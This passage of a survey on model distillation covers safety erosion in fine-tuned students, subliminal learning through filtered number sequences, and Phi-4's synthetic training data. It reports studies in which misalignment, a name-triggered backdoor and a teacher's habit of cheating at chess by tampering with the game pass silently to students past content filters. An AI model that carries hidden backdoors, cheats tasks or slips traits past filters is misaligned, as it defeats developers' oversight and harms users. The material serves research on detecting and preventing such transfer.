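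Jahan and Sun describe this as a teacher passing on its skill but not its alignment. However, a teacher that fails on two thirds of harmful prompts has little alignment to pass on. The 40-point drop in the student's safety score is more striking. Every example the student saw paired a medical question with a helpful answer, so it may simply have learned to answer all medical questions. The test had only 50 handwritten prompts, each worth 2 points, and an automatic filter judged the replies. An untuned model can also seem safe because its answers to harmful questions are too poor to be useful.

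In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested training on refusals as a possible remedy. Their teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of their test prompts. They collected its replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three students on them. The students' developers had already given them safety training. The test used 3,150 other prompts, some in languages missing from the training data, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They also tested the students' arithmetic on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

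| Student | Unsafe answers before (%) | Unsafe answers after (%) | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 92.1 | 87.5 |

The small rise for the Llama student could be chance. The other two rises persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, and Gemma's unsafe answers averaged about 20% across the repeats. Larger versions also got worse, by 7 points for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and by less than 1 point for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

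Zhang and colleagues trace part of the damage to the way o1-mini refuses. A judge model classed 57% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, which discussed a sensitive subject but left out the harmful part. For example, o1-mini might recount a controversial piece of history or take an unsafe role-play in a harmless direction. A small student that learns to discuss such subjects without learning where to stop will sometimes include harmful content that its teacher would have left out.

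When the researchers removed the boundary cases and retrained, the damage shrank, and in some cases distillation made the student safer than before. The losses in mathematics remained. This supports their explanation, though they call the experiment preliminary. They also think the new training overwrote some of the students' original safety training, and that the students may have magnified the teacher's occasional failures.

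Neither experiment shows that distillation is worse for safety than other kinds of fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless examples prepared by people had the same effect. A developer that fine-tunes an aligned model on answers from its own specialists runs a similar risk.

### Which behaviours pass, and on what data

The political and safety results seem to conflict because the students started with different behaviours. R1's students were trained on few censored answers and did not learn to censor. The medical student already refused harmful questions, but it was trained only on harmless ones, and that behaviour faded.

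Both results make sense if training on a teacher's ordinary answers also makes the student more likely to answer later prompts. R1's students had no strong habit of political censorship before distillation, at least if their base models resembled QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, which clearly refused only 13 of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 prompts. The training therefore left them as open as before. The medical student started with a habit of refusing, which the training weakened. The students of 2023 also fit this account. Their base models had no safety training, so ChatGPT's conversations, which included some abstentions, could only make them more careful.

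The distilled models in Kini and colleagues' study are an exception. They refused many more harmless ethics questions than their counterparts, and neither readiness to answer nor anything else in the study's results explains why.

A behaviour seems to pass on most reliably if it appears in the training data and always takes the same form. Ten identical refusals about Taiwan were enough to pass that behaviour on. Slanted text can work the same way. *Fortune* reports an experiment, without a teacher model, in which researchers trained a model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text. The trained model described China as democratic, whereas the unaltered model called it an autocracy. Refusals that depend on weighing up each case pass on much less reliably, even when the data contains thousands of them. Nobody has yet separated inherited social bias from the effects of further training.

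Deleting most of an over-cautious teacher's refusals before training should keep the student from copying that caution, but it also leaves a training set much like the medical student's, in which every question gets an answer. Developers who filter out the teacher's refusals therefore need to add some of their own, preferably short and plain ones, and to test the student on harmful requests before and after training.

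## Number sequences that carry a teacher's preferences

Developers can delete a teacher's refusals from a training set only if they can recognise them. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a teacher passed on a liking for owls through lists of numbers.

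### The owl experiment

The researchers used an ordinary assistant as the teacher, put a preference in its system prompt, and had it continue short sequences of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) quotes the opening of the system prompt as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." In a typical exchange from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher receives 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 with a request for up to ten more values, and replies with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436 and so on.

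A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining prompts and answers. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. In an example reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, GPT-4.1 answers "Dolphin" before this training and "Owl" after it.

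According to Nature Asia, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. Both students trained on numbers, so that alone can't explain the difference.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers, and students picked up harmful traits as well as harmless tastes. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers, began to give them too, although the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that students trained on a misaligned teacher's filtered reasoning traces gave misaligned replies to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

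The most informative control changed the student. A GPT-4.1 teacher passed its preference to a GPT-4.1 student but not to a Qwen model. If the numbers spelled out "owl" in some code, any capable model might have learned it. The failure suggests that the signal depends on the internal workings of one particular model. (Papers on this subject say that teacher and student must share a "base model", by which they mean the model both started from, even if it was already an assistant. "Starting model" is clearer here.)

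### One step of imitation

A short calculation shows why the starting model matters. Let d be the small change to the starting model's parameters that turned it into the teacher. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of the rate at which each output on the number prompts changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about Jd.

The student begins at the starting model and trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One training step of size a changes its parameters by

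a JᵀJd.

The inner product of this change with d is positive if the two point in broadly the same direction. It equals

d · (a JᵀJd) = a |Jd|².

A squared length is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, even though the student was imitating only numbers. If the teacher acquired d through a small training step that made "owl" a more likely answer, the student's step also makes "owl" more likely or, at worst, leaves its probability unchanged.

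Suppose a model has two parameters, and only the first affects its preference for owls. Its single output on number prompts rises by 0.2 for each unit of the first parameter and by 0.5 for each unit of the second. The teacher's first parameter is 1 higher than the starting model's, so its output is 0.2 higher. With a step size of *a* = 1, the student's first parameter rises by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and its second by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The student's preference for owls increases slightly, but its second parameter changes more, even though that parameter is the same in the teacher and the starting model.

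In a different model, the first parameter might lower the number output instead. Raising that output by 0.2 would then reduce the first parameter by 0.04, and the student would like owls less. In practice, the parameters of two unrelated models don't correspond to each other, so there is no reason to expect the student to shift toward the teacher's preference.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes how Cloud and his co-authors also tested the idea on small networks that read handwritten digits. Each network had spare outputs unrelated to the digits. The student began with the same weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. It became better at recognising digits, although it never saw a digit, a label or the teacher's digit scores. The 2015 student that learned about 3s without seeing any had been shown other digits.

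The calculation makes the owl result less mysterious, but it couldn't have predicted a figure of 60%. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the original proof a local statement, which guarantees the direction of the first step but not of the many that follow. The proof also sets no minimum size for the effect, and it assumes that the student sees the teacher's full outputs. The owl student saw only sampled numbers, which add noise. The filter removed some of these numbers, so the student was no longer imitating quite the same teacher. A system prompt also changes no parameters, so the calculation applies directly only to fine-tuned teachers, which Cloud and colleagues found can pass on preferences too.

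### How similar the models must be

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a preference passes to the student only when teacher and student share a starting model, varying one property at a time. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had released versions with different initial weights or training data. Teachers with a favourite animal wrote numbers, and students trained on those numbers under many settings. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control student to name the animal, and the typical gain in probability among those students.

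| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
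| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer also occurs between different models. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 229. But the effect is many times smaller than between copies of one Pythia model, so the condition holds as a rule of thumb. These models are tiny by current standards, with 160 million parameters in most of the Pythia tests.

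### A single direction

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the preference in the models' activations, the lists of internal values a model computes as it reads text. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can push a model towards a trait. The researchers averaged the difference that the prompt about cats made to the teacher's activations and treated the average as the teacher's steering vector. They then measured how training on the number sequences had shifted the student's activations.

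The two directions were closely aligned. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing numbers, with the system prompt still in place, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Cancelling the student's own shift removed more than half of its cat-related behaviour. Steering could not induce a preference for four of the 16 animals tested (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and preferences for these four also failed to pass through numbers.

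On this account, a vector for cats makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes unrelated choices, including which numbers the model writes, in ways peculiar to that model. The filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the changed choices of numbers. A student with the same internals can best reproduce those choices by learning the vector, and it acquires the liking for cats as a result. In a model with different internals, the same numbers don't correspond to the same vector.

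Blank and colleagues also concluded that subliminal learning needs two common training techniques. The first is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. The second is an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step separately for each parameter. Later results contradict both claims. With 25,800 number sequences, Feng and colleagues found that a student trained with LoRA at the lowest rank named the cat 87% of the time, while a student whose weights were all trained named it 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Plain gradient descent transferred it too, given enough different examples. Production datasets are often large, so a developer can't rely on full training to prevent the transfer.

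Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random draws that kept only how often each number came first. In the Pythia models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so much of the signal was in those frequencies. In OLMo models, it preserved only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of larger assistants had found that similar changes removed nearly all of the transfer.

### Skills, backdoors and cheating

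A favourite animal is a simple trait that a sentence in a prompt can produce. Dubiński and colleagues asked whether training data could also hide something more complex. They built a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a Qwen teacher on 50,000 examples of this mapping. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answered everyday instructions. A filter removed all digits and any words connected with the task.

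The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities. When it was trained on sampled text instead, it learned to answer with four numbers, but those numbers were useless.

A steering vector trained directly on the task matched the student's score of 39%. But on inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector's score fell to 11% and the student's only to 29%, so a single vector doesn't explain everything that passes from teacher to student. In another test, which used sampled text instead, training on the teacher's answers to everyday instructions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%. A Nemotron student trained on answers from a Qwen letter-counting teacher did not measurably outperform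 its control, although it could learn the task when taught directly.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained three teachers to answer in French if the prompt included a woman's name, then trained one student on each teacher's number sequences. The students answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French, with individual rates ranging from 15% to 39%. They never answered in French when the prompt had a man's name or no name.

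*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports the opposite for a different backdoor, which made the teacher refuse. Number sequences transferred knowledge linked to a benchmark but not the backdoor. The paper's explanation is that a broad trait changes almost all of the teacher's choices, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present.

The two results are compatible because Dubiński and colleagues made transfer unusually easy. They gave each student its teacher's probabilities and kept only the half of the answers most characteristic of that teacher. A student trained on sampled text alone needed about 3.4 million examples before it answered any of these prompts in French, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17%. A developer who has only text from a closed teacher probably wouldn't pick up such a backdoor by accident unless the dataset were enormous.

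The same researchers also tested a trait that a developer might fear more than a fondness for owls. They steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on its probabilities for number sequences cheated in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model and at most 7% for students of teachers not steered to cheat. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher cheated in at least half of them.

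### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Testing a student for hidden traits is difficult if the developer doesn't know which ones to look for, and even knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how data from a teacher with one preference changed a student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. Data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of saying "green" by a larger factor than its probability of saying "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher and setting, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one, and the two were often closely related.

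The wording of the test matters too. Feng and colleagues noticed that many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in stories. With direct questions, they would have missed most of the transfer.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to recover the trait from the data before any student learned it. They kept the starting model fixed and looked for the system prompt under which it would most probably have written the dataset. For a candidate prompt s, the average loss is

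loss(s) = entropy of the teacher's answers + KL(teacher ‖ starting model with prompt s).

The first term doesn't depend on s, and the second is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt, so in theory the data is enough to identify that prompt. Searching every possible text is impossible, so the researchers first optimised a "soft prompt", a string of numerical values used in place of words. They then asked the model to repeat its system prompt and built the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fitted the data.

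The search named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. For the cat data, it produced a description of an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The best earlier method was right in 7 of 20 runs, and seven others were never right. The search also found traits in datasets that had failed to change a student, which suggests that the signal is present more often than students absorb it. The search was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from steering instead of a prompt. It also needs access to the starting model's weights, which a customer of a closed teacher doesn't have.

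### Reducing the transfer, and the cost

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent the transfer during training. They added a penalty to the usual loss for moving away from the starting model:

loss = imitation loss + λ × KL(starting model ‖ student).

The researchers trained five models on a biased teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, then measured the unwanted preference and the gain in mathematics. The weight λ stayed at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then fell steadily to zero. Figures are in percentage points, and the average covers all five models.

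| Student | Rise in naming the animal, no penalty | Rise with penalty | Mathematics gain, no penalty | Mathematics gain with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.3 | 4.1 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Average | 3.3 | 0.9 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

The penalty lowered mathematics scores by less than a point on average, but the Llama student lost more than 7 points even though it had hardly acquired the preference. A developer that doesn't know whether its data contains a hidden trait can't tell in advance which result to expect. Paraphrasing the prompts left much of the transfer in place. Freezing the model's early layers reduced the transfer only partly and lowered mathematics scores more than the penalty did. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well than applying it early.

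These results seem to contradict those of Feng and colleagues, who found that holding a student close to its starting model made the transfer stronger. Students that barely acquired the cat preference without a penalty on the size of their weight changes showed it clearly with one. But the two penalties leave the student with different signals to imitate. With λ at 1, and ignoring a temperature setting, the student that minimises Yanagisawa and colleagues' loss lies halfway between the teacher and the starting model, which removes half of the teacher's signal. A penalty on weight changes leaves the signal intact and favours simple ways of fitting it, and a general liking for cats may be simpler than memorising thousands of sequences.

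This explanation is incomplete. Feng and colleagues also trained students on pairs of answers chosen to favour a hidden preference, and a stronger KL penalty increased the transfer in that case. Until someone tests both methods on the same data, developers should check that a penalty reduces the trait in their own training set-up. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that another method, STIFLE, identifies and prevents the transfer without harming task performance.

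### What filtering can remove

A filter can remove anything whose meaning it can detect, such as a named animal, a stock refusal or a subtle hint. Feng and colleagues describe earlier work in which preferences passed between model families through answers to ordinary instructions, even after an AI judge had removed suspicious answers. Follow-up studies found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and AI judges could often identify, so a better filter might remove them. In the number sequences, the signal is the teacher's choice of numbers, so a filter could remove it only by removing the data.

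A student's tendency to refuse can change in this way too. Konig and colleagues steered a Qwen teacher away from refusing, collected its answers to about 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student of the same model on them. With the strongest steering, the teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of harmful test prompts and the student to 60%, compared with 6% for a control student. About 61% of the damage passed to the student through text that any safety filter would accept. The effect was slower to appear in a Llama 2 student, which gave unsafe answers to only 5% of the prompts when its teacher did so to 45%, but to 25% when the teacher reached 94%.

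On-policy distillation leaves even less to filter, because none of the text comes from the teacher. Tang and colleagues found that the teacher's preferences still transfer, and that a few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Excluding animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it.

These conditions are most common when a developer distils its own models, because teacher and student often share a starting model, as they do at DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Cursor. The developer also has the teacher's probabilities, which carry more of the hidden signal than text does. A student of another company's closed model usually gets only text and has a different starting model, so it may pick up the teacher's visible habits but mostly not its hidden ones. R1's smaller students, which are built on Qwen and Llama models, are in a similar position.

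Buying data from another developer is not always safer, because many companies build on the same open models. A developer that fine-tunes a Qwen model may be using data from someone else's Qwen-based teacher without knowing how that teacher was trained. A developer that distils its own teacher can at least examine it, and can train a control student on answers from the unmodified starting model. If the two students behave differently on questions unrelated to the training data, the changes made to the teacher are the likely cause.

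## Phi-4 and GPT-4o: a student that beats its teacher on some tests

Most of the students described so far scored somewhat lower than their teachers. In December 2024 Microsoft claimed an exception with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that learned largely from text other models had written. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) name OpenAI's GPT-4o as its teacher and say that Phi-4 "substantially surpasses" it on science and mathematics questions.

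| Test | Subject | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult user requests | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| IFEval | Exact instructions | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| PhiBench | Microsoft's own unpublished questions | 56.2 | 72.4 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 3.0 | 39.4 |

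Microsoft compared Phi-4 with GPT-4o on 13 tests, and Phi-4 scored higher only on GPQA and MATH. Which model is better overall therefore depends on the questions. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) makes the general point that a student beats its teacher overall if its advantage on the inputs it handles better outweighs its deficit on the rest.

Unlike the developers of the 2023 ChatGPT imitators, Microsoft used model-written text in pretraining. Synthetic text and rewritten web pages made up 55% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens, so the teacher's output shaped the base model as well as the assistant.

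### How Microsoft made the data

The synthetic text began with seeds, human-written passages from web pages, books, scientific papers and code. A model turned each seed into an exercise, a discussion or a piece of reasoning, then criticised and revised its own draft. Microsoft built 50 kinds of dataset with such methods, totalling about 400 billion tokens. Minor errors in a seed could badly damage the text derived from it, so the team worked hard to get clean sources.

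Rewriting can help even if it adds no facts. A person's solution to a mathematics problem may start with the final answer, which a model can't predict before working through the problem. A model-written solution is easier to learn from because the model that wrote it predicted each token from the ones before it.

The team also collected tens of millions of human-written problems, many without a reliable solution. They had a model answer each of these several times and kept the most common answer. When choosing seed questions, the team discarded a question if every answer agreed, which they judged too easy, or if the answers were entirely inconsistent, which they judged too hard or ambiguous. Human questions improved Phi-4 substantially more than synthetic ones did.

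For code, the team could run the programs and test them. It also gave a model existing code and asked it to write an instruction that the code would satisfy. It kept the instruction and code as a pair only if code regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original.

After supervised fine-tuning, Phi-4 went through two rounds of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference data without fitting a separate reward model. The first round used "pivotal tokens", which sharply change the chance of reaching a correct answer. To find them, the team had a model finish a partial solution many times and counted its successes before and after each token. Each training pair contained a token that raised the success rate and an alternative that lowered it. Often neither token was a mistake. In one example, two ways of clearing fractions from an equation were equally valid,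 but the model succeeded more often with one of them.

For the second round, GPT-4o, another GPT-4 model and Phi-4 itself answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answers were better. This gave about 850,000 pairs.

| Step | What it adds to a single answer from the teacher |
|---|---|
| Human seeds and questions | Facts, problems and code from outside the teacher |
| Rewriting and revision | A form that is easier to learn, and the model's own criticism |
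| Voting | How often the model gives each answer |
| Running code | Whether the program works |
| Pivotal tokens | Known correct answers, and the steps that make success more likely |
| GPT-4o as judge | The teacher's choice between several models' answers |

Voting, revision and judging make fuller use of the models that produce the data, while human text, program tests and known answers add information from outside those models.

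After supervised fine-tuning, Phi-4 scored 77.1% on MATH, already ahead of GPT-4o. On GPQA it scored only 47.3% at that stage, rising to 53.6% after the pivotal-token round and 56.1% after a second round. A version trained without the pivotal-token round still scored 52.4%, so preference data judged by GPT-4o was enough to take Phi-4 past it. Some of the gain may be skill at the test's format, because GPQA is multiple-choice and more than half of the pivotal-token pairs came from multiple-choice questions.

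### What a vote can and can't correct

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the teacher gives the right one with probability p, independently each time. A majority of three is right if at least two of the answers are, which has the probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The same reasoning extends to 25 answers, where at least 13 must be right.

| One answer right | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 25 right |
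|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 84.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 15.4% |

Majority voting averages out random errors but makes systematic errors more consistent. A teacher might be right 60% of the time on some questions and 40% of the time on the rest. If the two kinds are equally common, it scores 50% whether it answers once or takes a majority vote over 25 answers. If four in five questions are of the first kind, voting raises its score from 56% to about 71%, but it also raises the share of wrong training labels on the remaining fifth from 60% to about 85%.

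When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. A common misconception can win in the same way. Microsoft's filter dropped questions on which the model's answers were unanimous, so it would remove an error that the model made every time, but an error made in nine attempts out of ten could pass.

Majority voting also exaggerates behavioural habits. The teacher in the lethal-dose example refused 70% of the time. If a developer took the majority of 25 replies, it would be a refusal about 98% of the time. A method that improves a student's mathematics could therefore also make it much more cautious than its teacher.

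*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) measured inherited errors in small classifiers for particle physics. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. But distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. The harm occurred on inputs where a student trained alone would have done better than the teacher.

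### Facts that Phi-4 doesn't know

SimpleQA tests recall of details such as the margin of victory in a 1906 by-election. A small model can store only a limited number of such facts, and reasoning exercises don't teach them. A 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained on synthetic data alone scored 12.1 points higher than the previous Phi model on programming but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Microsoft therefore kept ordinary web pages in Phi-4's training data.

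Phi-4's score of 3.0 also reflects a deliberate choice to train the model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. The team asked it each of a set of trivia questions several times. If it was usually right, the training example gave the correct answer. If it was usually wrong, the example gave an admission of ignorance written by GPT-4o.

This training avoids the guessing that Gudibande and colleagues warned of in 2023, but it can lower the SimpleQA score. A model that answers every question and gets 6% right scores 6. If it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and declines the rest, it scores about 5.6, although it makes up far fewer answers. The training explains only a little of the 36-point gap, since small models can answer just 5% to 10% of these questions. Phi-4 still makes up biographies when asked about a plausible but unfamiliar name.

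The weak IFEval score has a different cause. Abdin and colleagues say that they focused their synthetic data on questions and reasoning and gave little attention to strict instructions. Phi-4 passed its teacher in the skills that Microsoft built data for but stayed well behind it in this part of alignment.

### Contaminated tests

A student can also beat its teacher because test questions have leaked into its training data. This is a serious concern for Phi-4 because Microsoft collected a large number of problems from the web. Microsoft's filter removed training text that shared 13 consecutive words with a test question, ignoring common phrases, or that overlapped heavily with one in seven-word sequences. It caught a reworded puzzle about the weight of rowers because one long phrase was unchanged. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that such filters can miss rephrased questions, and their own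 method rephrases a huge amount of text.

To check the mathematics result, the Phi-4 team tested the model on the American AMC-10 and AMC-12 competitions of November 2024, which took place after all the training data had been collected. Phi-4 outscored much larger models on these 78 new questions. When the team chose the final model, it had seen the scores of two other candidates but not that model's score. This is good evidence that Phi-4's mathematical ability is real.

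The evidence on science is weaker, because no equally fresh test supports the GPQA result. GPQA's questions were original and meant to be absent from the web, which reduces the risk that they leaked into training data. GPT-4o led by 16 points on PhiBench, whose questions Microsoft wrote. If anything, PhiBench should have favoured Phi-4, because Microsoft had used it to guide the model's development. Microsoft also ran all of these checks itself.

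### Chess models that outplayed their players

A student can benefit from an implicit majority vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others on games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the record, without a board or the rules. At a temperature close to zero, where a model almost always picks its most probable option, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of about 1500.

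A model that fits such data perfectly gives each move the average of the players' probabilities for it. If it samples from that average, its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, it plays the most common move instead. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the most common move avoids most of their mistakes. For the model trained on the weakest players, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions.

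The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in its training games and suspect this was the reason. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that more than random errors separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. They also say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

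*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) extends the idea to experts with different specialities. If experts mostly write about their own fields, a model can learn each subject from whoever knows it best. It may also combine knowledge that no single expert had put together. The framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

A single teacher can also make random errors, which a student can average out by training on the teacher's majority answers. But the teacher could also take a majority vote over its own answers, so the student may beat one answer from its teacher and still do no better than the teacher with 25 attempts. Microsoft's comparison used a temperature of 0.5 for both models, without voting. GPT-4o might have closed some of the gap with majority voting, using much more computation per question.

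In *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) transferred a similar advantage from the teacher's prompt to the student. They gave Llama 3.1 405B long, task-specific prompts, some of which told it to reason step by step. They then trained students with 8 and 70 billion parameters to give the resulting answers to short prompts. On some datasets, the students matched or beat the accuracy the teacher reached when its prompt had no worked examples. This doesn't mean that they could beat the teacher at its best, because they had learned from the answers it gave to the longer prompts.

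### Born-again networks

A student can also surpass a teacher of the same size. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to copy teachers of identical design, starting each student from new random weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, one student had an error rate of 16.69%, compared with 17.69% for its teacher. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, three of the eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. Using each student as the next teacher brought gains for a few generations, then stopped helping.

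The teachers made mistakes on new images but classified almost every training image correctly, so their outputs on the training images gave these students the right labels. The same paper's language models fitted their training text much less closely, and the method worked for them only when the student also trained on the true text. *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) also trains on the true labels, shifting towards them from the teacher's outputs as training goes on, so that the teacher's errors have less influence at the end.

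Part of the benefit didn't come from the teacher's information about which classes are similar. When Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes, the student's error was 17.43%, still a little lower than the teacher's. The process also has limits. According to *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020), combining the predictions of all the generations works no better than combining those of the same number of models trained from scratch.

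### Sonnet, Opus and the students of 2026

In the earlier example, Claude Sonnet overtook Opus, and Nathan Lambert inferred in Interconnects that this was largely due to distillation. He thinks the model was Sonnet 3.5, and he says that leading developers keep some models private to generate training data. If Sonnet's teacher was an unreleased Opus, Sonnet may have beaten the released Opus without beating its teacher. Lambert calls such reversals unlikely and says they depend a lot on release dates.

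Published experiments are easier to judge because they report both scores. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) treats on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning in which the reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by a reference model's. It then multiplies that reward by a factor λ. By the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty, the ideal student is

new probability ∝ reference probability × (teacher probability / reference probability)^λ.

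With λ at 1, the student matches the teacher. A larger λ moves the student further in the direction the teacher moved from the reference, so the method, like voting, exaggerates the teacher's tendencies, whether good or bad. If the reference model takes the right step 40% of the time and the teacher 60%, a student trained with λ at 2 would take it 77% of the time. If the teacher had instead fallen from 60% to 40%, the student would fall to 23%.

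With a suitable λ above 1, one student surpassed all of its specialist teachers, which were the same size as the student. But the method doesn't always help. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that, compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, it raised a small student's average mathematics score from 42.9% to 47.1% with one teacher but lowered it from 50.7% to 44.4% with another.

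Fang and colleagues also found that much of what ordinary on-policy distillation corrects is style. The average gap between teacher and student was 3.5 times as large for tokens of wording and layout as for mathematical tokens. Their method sets the size of each correction by how far the student has moved from its base model, and uses the teacher only to decide which of those changes to reinforce. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 76.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 73.8% for its teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

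That teacher has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so the student isn't smaller by every measure. A student with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 53.1% with the same teacher and method. The margins are also small in *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026), where teacher and student come from the same model. The student scored 59.3 to the teacher's 57.2 with GPT-OSS-20B, and 36.2 to 35.3 on mathematics with DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it matched the teacher on mathematics and scored slightly lower on code.

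## GPT-4 trained by GPT-2: learning from a weaker teacher

A developer with the best available model has no stronger model to distil. It can pay people to judge the model's work, but they may eventually be unable to do so, for example when the work is a million lines of complicated code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI simulated this situation with existing models. A small model stood in for the human supervisor, and a much larger one for the model that people can no longer check.

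For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for half of the data, then used it to label the other half, keeping its mistakes. They fine-tuned one copy of the large model on these weak labels and another on correct labels, and called the second copy's score the ceiling. All the models came from one series built like GPT-4, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself.

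The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

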